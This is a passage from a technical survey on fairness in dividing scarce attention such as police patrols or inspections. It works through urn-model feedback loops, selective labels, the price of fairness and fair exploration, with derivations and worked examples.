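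The political theorist Jon Elster argued that because nobody can reliably predict the results of an allocation policy, people should concentrate on removing bias and prejudice from how decisions are made, and mostly accept the results. Fazelpour and colleagues find this too limited, because even a careful procedure sometimes produces results that somebody ought to overrule, and recognizing those cases requires judging the results.

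Defenders of formal definitions can reply that a formula doesn't have to describe a fixed target. Alamdari and colleagues' measures score entire histories, so they can count early harm as well as the final result. The objection is much stronger against per-round discovery rates or a rule that compares incident rates only in a late round. Formal definitions may also conflict less over time than at any one moment. Fazelpour and colleagues themselves point to a labor-market model in which a temporary policy that considers group membership leads to equality that lasts under a later policy that ignores group membership.

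Fazelpour and colleagues anticipate part of this reply, and warn that adding up the good and bad at each moment would miss the value of an early step taken for what it teaches, as in a clinical trial. A defender could answer that measures like those of Alamdari and colleagues score a policy by its expected history, including later rounds, so they would count the better decisions that exploratory visits to a neglected district make possible. But calculating that score requires a model of how the district will respond, and Fazelpour and colleagues doubt that such models are often reliable. The allocator could try the policy in several models and see whether it does tolerably well in all of them, which is close to the robustness they recommend. Someone would still have to decide how many months of worse service in one district a fairer division later would justify, and Fazelpour and colleagues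 deliberately offer no general answer.

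## Proofs about sending attention where incidents were found before

In the first example, the manager sent inspectors wherever they had found violations before, and kept favoring North even though the two districts were alike. Ensign and colleagues prove the long-run effect of such a rule for a police force with one officer and two districts.

### The urn model

The model represents the police records as an urn, a container of colored balls. Each red ball stands for an incident recorded in North, and each black ball for one recorded in South. Every day has three steps:

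1. The allocator draws a ball at random, notes its color and puts it back. The officer goes to North if the ball is red and to South if it is black.
2. The officer finds an incident with probability $\lambda_N$ in North or $\lambda_S$ in South.
3. If the officer finds an incident, the allocator adds a ball of that district's color. Otherwise the urn stays the same.

So if seven of ten balls are red, the officer has a 70% chance of going to North.

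The urn doesn't record visits. A day when the officer finds nothing in South looks the same as a day when nobody goes there, because neither adds a black ball. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2019) identifies this as one way an algorithm can inherit bias from earlier decisions, because everyone the decision-maker passed over appears in the data as having had no incidents.

The urn is a simplified version of software such as PredPol, which adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict crime. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) quotes an explanation that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere. They record an earthquake wherever it happens, but officers discover crime only where somebody has sent them.

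### Equal incident rates

Suppose the officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident in either district, and let $x$ be the share of red balls. Each day adds, on average, $0.1x$ red balls and $0.1(1-x)$ black ones, so new balls arrive in the same proportions as the old ones, and the share has no tendency to move toward one half. Chance can change the share a lot at first, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and eventually the share settles.

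Where it settles is random. Using a theorem they take from Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, Ensign and colleagues show that the final share follows a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

$$x^{n_r-1}(1-x)^{n_b-1},$$

where $n_r$ and $n_b$ are the numbers of red and black balls at the start. With one ball of each color, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. With seven red and three black, the final share of red averages 70%, and there is a 9% chance that South ends up with more than half of the visits. With 70 and 30, the final share is almost always between 60% and 80%. So a longer history of lopsided records makes a lopsided future more certain.

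The incident rate doesn't appear in the formula. It affects how fast the urn fills, but not the final split. If the allocator ignored the records and flipped a coin every day, the officer would find about the same number of incidents in each district, and the records would show that the districts are alike.

*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (2020) applies the same urn model to people whom courts assess repeatedly. Each high-risk rating makes another more likely. The model starts with one ball of each color, so people who begin with identical records can end up with any long-run share of high-risk ratings.

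### Unequal incident rates

Now suppose the officer finds an incident on 10% of visits to North and 11% of visits to South. If the urn starts half red and half black, 47.6% of the next balls added are red on average, which is North's true share of the incidents. Once the urn reflects that share, the officer visits North less often, and only 45.2% of the balls added next are red. As this repeats, South's slightly higher rate keeps shifting the urn toward black.

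On average, the share of red balls moves in the direction of

$$f(x) = -(\lambda_S - \lambda_N)\,x(1-x).$$

Renlund proves that the share in such an urn settles at a value where $f(x)=0$, here 0 or 1. It can't settle at 1, because a single black ball is enough to start it drifting away. The officer therefore ends up going to South all the time, with probability 1. Ensign and colleagues get this result by replacing the random additions with their averages, but earlier theorems for random additions lead to the same conclusion.

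The same behavior is useful in clinical trials, where statisticians use these urns so that more and more patients get the better treatment (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Asymptotic properties of a multicolored random reinforced urn model*). An allocator whose only goal is to find as many incidents as possible could defend the urn in the same way, since sending the officer to South every day finds 11 incidents per 100 visits, compared with about 10.5 under a proportional division. Ensign and colleagues count the result as a failure because their goal is proportional policing, and because the urn makes South look far worse than North when the two are nearly the same.

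The result also concerns the very long run. Sariev, Fortini and Petrone (2021), in *Infinite-color randomly reinforced urns with dominant colors*, prove that after $n$ rounds the share of the lower-rate color shrinks roughly like

$$n^{-(1-\lambda_{\text{low}}/\lambda_{\text{high}})}.$$

With rates of 10% and 11%, the exponent is $-1/11$, so halving North's share takes $2^{11}$, or 2,048, times as many rounds. If North's share had fallen to 20% after three years, it would take about 6,000 years to reach 10%. With rates of 5% and 10%, halving takes only four times as many rounds. So when districts have nearly equal rates, their starting records and early luck matter much more in practice than which district has the higher rate.

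### Adding reported incidents

Reported incidents enter the records wherever the officer is. Ensign and colleagues give discovered incidents a weight $w_d$ and reported ones a weight $w_r$, which add up to 1. They assume that both kinds follow the true rates. The share of red balls then settles at a root of

$$w_d(\lambda_S-\lambda_N)x^2-\big[w_d(\lambda_S-\lambda_N)+w_r(\lambda_N+\lambda_S)\big]x+w_r\lambda_N=0.$$

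For example, let North have 3.69 incidents a day and South 2.82, which are the figures Ensign and colleagues use for two districts in Oakland. These are average counts instead of probabilities, but the equation is the same. North's true share is $3.69/6.51$, or 56.7%. With equal weights, reports add 1.845 red and 1.41 black balls a day on average. The officer's finds add another $1.845x$ red and $1.41(1-x)$ black. The urn settles when new balls arrive in the same proportions as the balls already in it:

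$$x=\frac{1.845(1+x)}{1.845(1+x)+1.41(2-x)}.$$

This rearranges to

$$-0.435x^2-2.82x+1.845=0,$$

whose roots are 0.599 and $-7.08$. A share can't be negative, so North gets 59.9% of the visits, about three percentage points too many. (Ensign and colleagues also give a simpler approximation, but here it would put the share at 65.4%.)

The size of the error depends on the weights:

| Weight on discovered incidents | North's long-run share of visits |
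|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% (the true share) |
| 0.1 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 59.9% |
| 0.9 | 77.6% |
| 0.99 | 96.9% |
| 1 | 100% |

Ensign and colleagues correctly emphasize that reports never remove the error completely unless the allocator ignores discovered incidents or the districts have equal rates, in which case there is little point in predicting anything. But the table shows that a moderate number of accurate reports prevents most of the error. With rates of 10% and 11%, giving reports half the weight lowers South's final share from 100% to 53.6%, close to its true share of 52.4%. The runaway result is therefore most relevant to offenses that people rarely report.

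### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues correct the urn with one extra step. After a find, the allocator draws a second ball, and adds the new ball only if the two drawn balls have different colors. A find in North then counts with probability $1-x$ and a find in South with probability $x$. The average additions per day are

$$x\,\lambda_N(1-x)\ \text{ red and }\ (1-x)\,\lambda_S\,x\ \text{ black.}$$

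The factor $x(1-x)$ is the same for both, so new balls enter the urn in proportion to the true rates, no matter how the officer divides the visits. With rates of 10% and 11%, the shares in the urn settle at 47.6% and 52.4%.

Suppose both districts have a rate of 10%, and the officer makes 900 of 1,000 visits to North and the rest to South. The officer finds about 90 incidents in North and 10 in South. The allocator keeps a tenth of the incidents from North and nine-tenths of those from South, which leaves about nine from each district.

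Survey statisticians get the same result without discarding anything, by *inverse-probability weighting*. If a survey interviews one in ten city residents but only one in a hundred villagers, each villager's answer counts ten times as much. In the policing example, the allocator would divide North's 90 finds by 0.9 and South's 10 by 0.1, which gives 100 for each. Ensign and colleagues describe their correction as a version of this method (the Horvitz–Thompson estimator) that drops finds at random instead of reweighting them. Dropping finds is easy to add to existing software because the allocator only has to filter the input data. But it loses information, since the allocator discards 82 of the 100 finds in this example.

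Both methods require the allocator to know how likely each visit was, and no weight can correct for a district that had no chance of a visit. The version that compares two colors works only for two districts. With three districts whose rates are 10%, 10% and 20%, it settles at 20%, 20% and 60% of the visits, although the correct shares are 25%, 25% and 50%. Weighting each find by the inverse of the chance of a visit still gives the correct shares.

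For records that include reports, Ensign and colleagues propose that the allocator drop finds as before and also give full weight to reports from the district that the officer didn't visit. In the example with 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, either change alone brings North to its true share of 56.7%. Making both changes overcorrects slightly, to 55.2%.

A simpler remedy is to also record visits and divide finds by visits, as under random discovery. Yang and colleagues prove that the average number of balls added per draw converges to the true average for every color, including colors whose share of the draws shrinks to zero, because draws of those colors never stop. The allocator would eventually learn that the rates are 10% and 11%, even as one group's share of visits shrinks to zero.

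### Correcting only partly

Real officials probably know that more patrols lead to more recorded crime, but may not adjust enough for it. Hübert and Little (2023), in *A Behavioural Theory of Discrimination in Policing*, model a police chief who divides time between two groups. If a group's true crime rate is $p$ and it gets a share $w$ of the time, the chief believes its rate is

$$\tilde p=\frac{w\,p}{(1-\nu)\,w+\nu}.$$

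The number $\nu$ measures the mistake. When $\nu = 0$, the chief adjusts fully and has the correct belief. When $\nu = 1$, the chief treats the number of crimes found as the crime rate.

In their main example, a chief without prejudice divides time in proportion to the believed rates. If group A's true rate is $r$ times group B's, A's share of the time settles at

$$\frac{r-\nu}{(1-\nu)(1+r)},$$

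unless that exceeds a cap on how unequal the division can be. With rates of 11% and 10%, a chief who adjusts fully gives A 52.4% of the time. The share rises to 57.1% when $\nu$ is 0.5 and to 95.2% when it is 0.9. When $\nu$ is 1, the chief behaves like the urn, and A's share grows until it reaches the cap.

If the rates are equal and the chief has no prejudice, the division settles at half and half for any $\nu$ below 1. So when rates are equal, the urn's random split occurs only if no adjustment is made, whereas existing differences are exaggerated whenever the adjustment is incomplete.

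Prejudice has the same effect as a difference in crime rates. A chief who would rather catch offenders from group A sends more patrols to A, finds more crime, and comes to sincerely believe that A's crime rate is higher. Hübert and Little also show that this mistaken belief can spread, because officers who share records with a prejudiced colleague learn from what that colleague finds. They suggest testing whether mistaken beliefs cause the disparity by giving officers accurate crime rates from an independent source. If the disparity doesn't shrink, mistaken beliefs weren't the cause.

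### Relaxing the assumptions

The runaway result also holds with more than one officer and more than two districts. Yang and colleagues allow several draws per round and any number of colors, and the color with the highest average still takes over. If several colors tie for the highest, they divide the draws among themselves at random. The theorem requires every draw to add at least one ball, whereas officers often find nothing. Earlier results that Yang and colleagues review drop this requirement when balls are drawn one at a time. In *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which simulates 40 officers patrolling Baltimore, patrols were also spread less evenly after 300 days than at the start.

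More officers do change the result if they run out of incidents to find. Suppose ten inspectors work under precise discovery and each district has six violations every day. If North gets eight inspectors, they find six violations, and the two in South find two. North then has 75% of the finds with 80% of the inspectors, so its allocation falls until it reaches six. Any split that gives each district between four and six inspectors persists, because every inspector finds one violation. Attention no longer ends up in one district, though the starting records still influence the split.

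The runaway result can also fail if attention prevents incidents. Suppose an officer's constant presence would cut a district's rate by a fifth, and a part-time presence by proportionally less. If South starts at 11% and the other district at 10%, South's share of the visits settles at about 71%, where both districts have 9.4 incidents per 100 visits. If constant presence cuts the rate by less than about 9%, South still ends up with all the visits. The split may never settle if police react late. *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response* (2026) models police who act on old data and suppress one hotspot while another forms elsewhere, so crime keeps rising and falling.

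The correction depends most on the assumption about reports. Suppose North and South each have three incidents a day, but people in South report only half of theirs. With equal weights on reports and finds, the uncorrected urn gives North two-thirds of the visits. Dropping finds as Ensign and colleagues recommend still gives North 62.7%, because the correction doesn't change the misleading reports. They acknowledge that their remedies might fail when reporting differs between areas. The same problem arises if officers discover incidents more readily in one district, because the corrected urn reproduces the rates at which officers find incidents rather than the true rates.

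The proofs also assume that the allocator keeps every record forever. If old records expire, new ones never lose their influence, and Renlund's theorem no longer applies. Ensign and colleagues know of no theory for that case and rely on simulations.

### Decisions that hide their own errors

In the urn model, a random draw decides where the officer goes. If the allocator instead always chose the color with more balls, a start of seven red and three black would send the officer to North every day, even if South's rate were five times as high.

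In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) similarly find that when machine-learning models train on the outputs of earlier models, bias is more stable if those outputs behave like random samples from the training data. If 70% of ambiguous examples have a certain label, a model that assigns that label 70% of the time preserves the proportion, while one that always picks the more likely label raises it to 100%.

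In lending and hiring, a decision-maker often observes outcomes only for the people it accepts. Researchers call this *selective labels*. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) studies the extreme case, in which a model rejects everyone of a certain type in every round. The lender never observes whether those people would have repaid a loan, so retraining can't correct a mistake. Such exclusion can begin with unrepresentative or noisy data, a temporary tightening of the approval standard, or a change in the population.

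The usual measures of accuracy can hide the problem. In one simulation by Chien and colleagues, the initial data contained no good borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants, and the model rejected the whole group in every round. They measured how often a model ranks a good borrower above a bad one. On the data it had collected, the faulty model scored 0.81, slightly better than the 0.80 of a model with representative data. On the whole population, the faulty model scored 0.66 and the other model 0.76. They recommend approving some applicants at random, or telling rejected applicants what they could change to be approved. Random approvals will harm some borrowers, who will default and damage their credit.

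Selective labels also make fairness hard to measure. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can observe whether that person would have returned to court, so a test on the available cases measures a model's errors only among people whom judges released. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) examines what we can still learn from such data about the best achievable combinations of accuracy and fairness.

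*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) considers filling in the missing outcomes with predictions. Whether this helps depends on how the prediction errors differ between groups. If the predictions overstate the rate by two percentage points in both groups, the estimated gap between them is still correct, but if they do so in only one group, the estimate is off by two points. Requiring equal acceptance rates avoids the problem, because the decision-maker can check those rates without knowing any outcomes.

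Missing outcomes don't always prevent an allocator from learning a good division. In a later paper, Ensign, Frielder and colleagues (2018), in *Decision making with limited feedback*, consider $k$ officers and $d$ districts under precise discovery. The allocator wants to minimize missed crimes, which it can't see, but it can see how many officers caught nothing. For any division of the officers,

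$$\text{missed crimes}-\text{idle officers}=\text{total crimes}-k.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how officers are divided, so a division that leaves one fewer officer idle also misses one fewer crime. In the restaurant example, sending seven inspectors to North and three to South misses three violations and leaves one inspector idle, while sending five to each misses two and leaves none idle.

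Ensign and colleagues use this equivalence to construct a learning method. Over $T$ days, it misses more crimes than the best fixed division would have, but the expected excess grows no faster than $kd\sqrt{kT}$. Over 100 times as many days, this bound is only ten times as large, so the average excess per day approaches zero. If residents reported every crime, the bound would improve to $kd\sqrt{T\log k}$, which grows at the same rate over time. The runaway urn therefore results from how the allocator uses its incomplete records, and a better method can learn from the same finds. But the guarantee covers only the total number of missed crimes, which could all be in one district.

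## Proofs about learning a fair division from incomplete counts

Elzayn and colleagues add a fairness rule to this learning problem. As before, attention doesn't change the incident distributions, and under precise discovery the allocator sees only the incidents it finds. It has to learn to divide its attention so that it finds as many incidents as possible while keeping the discovery rates of any two groups within $\alpha$ of each other. Elzayn and colleagues first solve the problem for an allocator that knows the distributions, then ask what one that doesn't know them can learn.

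### Where to send the next unit

Leave fairness aside for a moment. Under precise discovery, the third unit in a group is useful only on days when the group has at least three incidents. Let $T_i(k)$ be the probability that group $i$ has at least $k$ incidents, which statisticians call a *tail probability*. The expected number of incidents that $v$ units find is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\min(v, c_i)] = T_i(1) + T_i(2) + \dots + T_i(v),$$

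so one more unit adds $T_i(v+1)$. Since $T_i(k)$ never rises as $k$ grows, each extra unit in a group is worth no more than the one before. The allocator can therefore assign units one at a time, each to the group where it is most likely to find something, and will never need to reverse an earlier choice. Elzayn and colleagues take this method from Ganchev, Kearns and colleagues (2012), in *Censored Exploration and the Dark Pool Problem*. Dark pools are private stock exchanges, and a trader who offers shares in one learns only how many of them sold.

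Suppose the counts in two groups follow Poisson distributions, which describe incidents that occur independently at a constant average rate. Group A averages two incidents a day and group B averages five. The chance that each unit finds something is:

| Unit | Group A (mean 2) | Group B (mean 5) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| Second | 59.4% | 96.0% |
| Third | 32.3% | 87.5% |
| Fourth | 14.3% | 73.5% |
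| Fifth | 5.3% | 56.0% |
| Sixth | 1.7% | 38.4% |

With six units, the allocator picks the six largest numbers in the table, which gives two units to A and four to B. On average, these units find 1.46 incidents in A and 3.56 in B, or 5.02 in total.

Elzayn and colleagues print a slightly different rule, which gives the next unit to the group with the largest $T_i(v_i+1) - T_i(v_i)$. This appears to be a slip, because the difference is minus the probability of exactly $v_i$ incidents, so the rule favors whichever group is least likely to have exactly that many. In the example, it would give one unit to A and five to B and find only 4.99 incidents. Ganchev and colleagues use $T_i(v_i+1)$ alone, and the proof by Elzayn and colleagues also fits that version.

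### Adding a cap on the gap

A fair division also depends on the discovery rates. Elzayn and colleagues average the daily rate, which has no value on a day without incidents, so these figures leave such days out:

| Units | Discovery rate in A | Discovery rate in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.7% | 25.8% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 48.2% |
| 3 | 94.7% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 79.7% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 88.8% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 94.2% |

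The best division of six units, two and four, has a gap of 4.3 percentage points. A cap of 5 points therefore costs nothing.

With only five units, fairness does have a cost. The division that finds the most incidents is one unit for A and four for B, which finds 4.43 but has a gap of 22 points. If the cap is 20 points, the allocator can find the best fair division as follows:

1. Guess which group will have the highest discovery rate and how many units it will get.
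2. Work out the fewest and the most units that each other group can have if its rate is to be no higher than the guessed one, and no more than $\alpha$ below it.
3. Give each of those groups its minimum. If this takes more units than there are, drop the guess.
4. Assign any remaining units one at a time to the group where the next one is most likely to find something, without exceeding any group's maximum.
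5. Repeat this for every possible guess and keep the division that finds the most incidents.

One guess, for example, is that A has the highest rate and gets two units. A's rate is then 84.0%, so B's must be between 64.0% and 84.0%, which takes three or four units. Giving B the minimum of three uses up the budget, and this division finds 4.29 incidents. No other guess does better, so the price of fairness is 4.43/4.29, or 1.03. With $G$ groups there are $G(V+1)$ guesses, which is 12 here. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the method always finds the best fair division in a reasonable time.

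With a cap of 10 points, the best fair division sends one unit to A and three to B. This finds 3.69 incidents and leaves the fifth unit idle, because adding it to either group would make the gap too large. If the cap is 8 points, the only fair division leaves all five units idle.

These problems arise because units can't be split, and a lottery can largely solve them. With six units, the allocator could use the two-and-four division on seven days out of eight and give one unit to A and five to B on the other day. The average discovery rate would be about 81% in both groups, and the allocator would discover only about 0.004 fewer incidents a day. Elzayn and colleagues show how to calculate the best lottery for any discovery model, if the allocator has to stay within its budget only on average.

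### How high the price can go under precise discovery

In the examples so far, the price of fairness was low as long as the cap was not too tight. Elzayn and colleagues don't prove a limit on this price for precise discovery, but Donahue and Kleinberg (2019) do in *Fairness and Utilization in Allocating Resources with Uncertain Demand*. They divide average finds by average incidents instead of averaging the daily rates. On this measure, giving two units to A and four to B yields rates of 72.9% and 71.3%.

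Donahue and Kleinberg prove that the price of fairness has no upper limit when units can't be divided. Their proof leads to examples like this one. An allocator has 100 units for 102 groups, and the percentages of incidents it finds in any two groups may differ by at most 10 points. One group has ten incidents every day, and the others have nine each. At least two groups must get no units, so the allocator may not find more than 10% of the incidents in any group. A single unit in a group with nine incidents would already find 11% of them. The allocator can therefore use only one unit, in the group with ten incidents, and it finds one incident a day instead of 100.

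If the allocator can divide units or use lotteries, the price of fairness is at most $1/\alpha$. To prove this, start with the division that finds the most incidents, and reduce the attention to every group whose rate is above $\alpha$ until its rate is exactly $\alpha$. The division is now fair because all the rates are between 0 and $\alpha$. Each group keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of its original finds, since no rate was above 100%. A cap of 10 points can therefore reduce the number of incidents found by at most 90%. This guarantee is weak, but it holds for any distribution.

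With a cap of zero, the price has no upper limit, even if units are divisible. Suppose group 1 has ten incidents on half of the days and none on the others, while group 2 has 100 incidents on one day in 20. Both average five a day. Ten units placed in group 1 find all five on average. Equal discovery rates require ten times as many units in group 2 as in group 1, but units in group 2 find nothing on 19 days out of 20. Dividing the ten units this way finds an average of 0.91 incidents a day across both groups. The price is therefore 5.5, and it keeps growing if group 2's incidents come in rarer and larger bursts.

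Donahue and Kleinberg also found a large class of distributions for which a fair division discovers as many incidents as any other. If the groups' distributions are stretched copies of one another, giving each group units in proportion to its average number of incidents makes the next unit equally likely to be useful in every group. This division finds the most incidents, and it also makes the discovery rates exactly equal. Exponential distributions meet this condition, and so do Weibull distributions with the same shape, which can describe quantities with occasional extreme values.

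Poisson distributions don't quite have this property, because counts with a larger mean vary less relative to that mean. That explains the small gap between 72.9% and 71.3%. For power-law distributions, in which very large values are more common, Donahue and Kleinberg prove an upper limit on the price of fairness that depends only on the number of groups. The limit is 3 for two groups, but the prices they calculated were typically around 1.1. So the price of fairness depends less on how many incidents each group has than on whether the groups' incidents follow similar patterns over time.

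### The price under random discovery

Under random discovery, a unit in group $i$ finds $\mu_i = \mathbb{E}[c_i]/m_i$ incidents on average, where $m_i$ is the number of people in the group. Call the group with the highest $\mu_i$ group 1, and assume it has at least $V$ people. The allocator finds the most incidents, $\mu_1 V$, by sending every unit there. Exact fairness instead requires units in proportion to population, so group 1 gets $V m_1/M$, where $M$ is the total population. In the worst case the other groups have no incidents at all, and the price is

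$$\frac{\mu_1 V}{\mu_1 V m_1/M} = \frac{M}{m_1}.$$

For two groups of equal size this is 2. The earlier example with 20 and 5 incidents had a price of 1.6 because the units sent to the second group also found some incidents. If the group with the highest rate is only 1% of the population, the price can reach 100.

A cap above zero lets group 1 have a rate $\alpha$ higher than the others. If the others all have a rate of $r$, the budget requires $m_1(r+\alpha) + (M-m_1)r = V$. Solving for $r$ gives the number of units for group 1,

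$$v_1 = \frac{m_1\,[V+\alpha(M-m_1)]}{M},$$

so the worst-case price is

$$\frac{V}{v_1} = \frac{VM}{m_1\,[V+\alpha(M-m_1)]}$$

when $\alpha$ is below $V/m_1$. Above that, the allocator can send everything to group 1 without breaking the rule, and the price is 1.

Elzayn and colleagues print a different formula in their theorem, $M/[m_1+\alpha(M-m_1)]$. Their appendix derives the expression given here, then replaces it with this simpler one, which is at least as large. For caps above zero, the two agree only when $V = m_1$, and the example they use to show that their formula is exact has groups of that size. For smaller budgets, the printed formula is a valid upper limit but overstates the price. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, 100 units and a cap of 5 points. Group 1 can have 75 units and the other group 25, so the worst-case price is 1.33, while the printed formula gives 1.90.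 As the cap approaches 10 points, the true price falls smoothly to 1, while the printed one is still 1.82 just below that cap and then drops abruptly to 1.

### Why certainty about fairness needs so much exploration

So far the allocator has known how often each count occurs. If it doesn't know this and its only goal is to find many incidents, it can learn what it needs without assuming anything about the distributions. Ganchev and colleagues use the Kaplan–Meier method, which breaks a tail probability into steps. The chance of at least three incidents is the chance of a first, times the chance of a second given a first, times the chance of a third given two. The allocator estimates each step from the days on which it sent enough units to tell. Where it lacks data, it assumes that the next unit is as likely to be useful as the last one it knows about. This assumption is deliberately optimistic,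 so the allocator tries larger amounts wherever they might find more incidents. Ganchev and colleagues prove that the method gets close to the best division in a manageable number of rounds.

Fairness requires more information than maximizing discoveries does. An allocator can decide where an extra unit would find the most incidents if it knows only the chance that the unit will be useful. To calculate a discovery rate, it must also know how many incidents it is missing, even on days when there are far more than it can find.

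Elzayn and colleagues turn this into an impossibility result. Suppose a group has 1,000 people and the cap is 0.01 percentage points. On four days out of five, the group has fewer than 498 incidents. On the fifth day it either always has 499 or always has 1,000, and the allocator doesn't know which. If the allocator sends fewer than 500 units, every unit finds an incident on the fifth day in either case, so the records look the same. But for any such number of units, the discovery rates in the two cases differ by more than 0.02 points, so another group's rate can't be within 0.01 points of both.

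To be confident of ending with a fair division, the allocator therefore has to send at least 500 units to this group, and it has to do so repeatedly, because the revealing days are rare. In general, it must send at least half as many units as a group has people, for a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha\, m_i},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance of ending with an unfair division that it is willing to accept. The same holds for every group, so any learner with this guarantee has to flood each of them in turn. Elzayn and colleagues call this brute-force exploration and consider it unreasonable for a police force. If the largest group has more than $2V$ people, the allocator doesn't have enough units to do it at all.

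The theorem covers only very strict caps, those below $1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the size of the largest group. For a group of 1,000 people, that is 0.05 percentage points. A similar argument works for looser caps, such as 5 points, when the allocator sends many units. If a group has 499 incidents every day, 250 units find 50% of them, and if it has 1,000, they find 25%. The allocator can't tell these cases apart until it sends the group 500 units. Such distributions are contrived, though, and an allocator that can rule them out in advance has a much easier task.

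### Assuming a Poisson distribution

Elzayn and colleagues assume that each group's counts follow a Poisson distribution, which approximates daily crime reports in Philadelphia. The mean $\lambda$ determines the whole distribution, so the allocator can infer from small counts how common large ones are. Suppose the allocator sends one unit a day to a group and finds an incident on 86.5% of days. The Poisson probability of at least one incident is $1-e^{-\lambda}$, so $\lambda$ must be about 2. The allocator can then calculate the discovery rate for any number of units, even though it has never sent more than one.

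The learning method starts with an equal split. After each round, it estimates each group's mean as the value that makes the finds so far most likely, allowing for censored counts. It then calculates the best fair division for those estimates and uses it in the next round.

This method can fail if an early estimate is so low that the calculation gives some group no units. The estimate for that group then stops changing, because with no units the allocator finds nothing there, whatever the group's true mean. Elzayn and colleagues prevent this by having the allocator repeat the previous round's division whenever the calculation leaves any group without units. The method also needs at least as many units as groups, because it starts from an equal split, rounded down, which would otherwise give every group zero.

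With these rules, the division converges to the best fair one. The proof accounts for observations that aren't independent, since each day's division depends on earlier finds. For a limited number of rounds, the guarantee depends on $D$, the largest error in the probability that the estimated distributions give to any event. With high probability, the gap between groups is at most $\alpha + 4D$, and the allocator finds at most $4DGV$ fewer incidents than the best division with a gap of at most $\alpha - 4D$. If $D$ is 0.01 and the cap $\alpha$ is 5 points, the actual gap could be 9 points, while the division used for comparison has a gap of at most 1 point. With two groups and six units, the shortfall could be nearly half an incident per round.

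A more serious weakness is the assumption that incidents follow a Poisson distribution. If one unit finds something in a group on 86.5% of days, the group could have one incident on each of those days, or 100. The Poisson method would estimate an average of 2 a day in both cases. Its estimated discovery rate would then be much too high for the group with 100, and the finds from single visits would not reveal the error. Elzayn and colleagues prove that other distributions with a single unknown number would also work, but the allocator still has to choose the right family. It can check its choice by occasionally sending more units than the calculation recommends, which is a mild form of the exploration the assumption was meant to avoid.

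### Fairness in every round of learning

Elzayn and colleagues guarantee a fair division only after enough rounds. Until then, the allocator uses divisions that are fair according to its estimates, which may be far off. Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Opportunity in Online Classification with Partial Feedback*, require fairness in every round. In their model, people apply one at a time for something like a loan, and the lender sees outcomes only for those it approves. The rule limits the difference between two groups' *false positive rates*, the share of applicants who get a loan among those who wouldn't repay it. The same method works for the share of good applicants whom the lender rejects.

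The lender must obey the rule before it has any data. Bechavod and colleagues make this possible by having the lender approve everyone at first. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 100%, so the rates are equal, and the lender sees every outcome. It uses these outcomes to discard the approval policies that look unfair, and continues learning with the rest.

They compare the lender's mistakes with those of the best policy that meets the original cap. Over $T$ applicants, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the lender can achieve

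$$\text{extra mistakes} \approx T^{2s} \quad\text{with}\quad \text{extra gap} \approx T^{-s}$$

for any $s$ between 1/4 and 1/2. For 10,000 applicants, $s = 1/4$ means about 100 extra mistakes and a gap that may exceed the cap by 10 points. With $s = 1/3$, the extra gap shrinks to 4.6 points, but there are about 460 extra mistakes.

Bechavod and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this trade-off. They construct two almost identical populations and two accurate policies, only one of which is fair in each population. The number of observations the lender needs to tell the populations apart is inversely proportional to the square of the tolerated gap, so halving the gap quadruples the observations needed. Until it has them, the lender has to rely heavily on approving everyone or rejecting everyone, and both lead to many mistakes.

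This solution is hard to apply to scarce attention, because ten inspectors can't begin by visiting every restaurant. Under random discovery, the allocator can be fair from the first day without any data by dividing visits in proportion to the number of restaurants in each group. Under precise discovery, the fair division depends on the unknown counts. The only option certain in advance to be fair is to make no visits, but then the allocator learns nothing about the counts.

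Other researchers study fairness between individuals, which requires treating similar people similarly. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (2022) also deals with selective labels, and uses a panel that reports unfair treatment. Its method aims to shrink both excess errors and unfairness toward zero on average, which allows more unfairness early on than Bechavod and colleagues would. *Monotone Individual Fairness* (2024) also covers selective labels, with university admissions as another example.

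### Who bears the cost of exploration

A learner that ends with a fair division may still have placed most of the burden of learning on one group. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, study this problem for decisions such as choosing medical treatments. Suppose group A has a treatment that works 60% of the time, and group B has one that works 90% of the time. Doctors want to test a new treatment that both groups could use, and which in fact works 50% of the time. Each test lowers the chance of success by 10 percentage points for a patient in A and by 40 for a patient in B. Doctors can therefore learn with the smallest loss of successful treatments by testing only on A, the group whose existing treatment is already worse.

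Baek and Farias prove that this is a general pattern. Under broad conditions, a policy that minimizes the total loss from learning leaves some group with no benefit from sharing information. Here that group is A, which would have had to run the same tests on its own, while B learns from them without bearing any of the loss. They propose applying Nash welfare to each group's reduction in loss compared with learning alone, which ensures that every group benefits. With $G$ groups, their method achieves at least a fraction on the order of $1/\sqrt{G}$ of the greatest possible reduction. In a case study with patient data on the blood thinner warfarin, it balanced the reductions across racial and age groups with only a small increase in the total loss.

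*Signed Exposure* (2026), a paper on attention that can harm the people who receive it, points out that a learning system sends attention to some people because it is uncertain about them. When that attention is unwanted, these exploratory visits are themselves a burden. In the paper's model, equalizing the burden between groups makes learning barely harder. Choosing what to equalize is more difficult, because different kinds of equality still conflict after the system has learned everything it needs.

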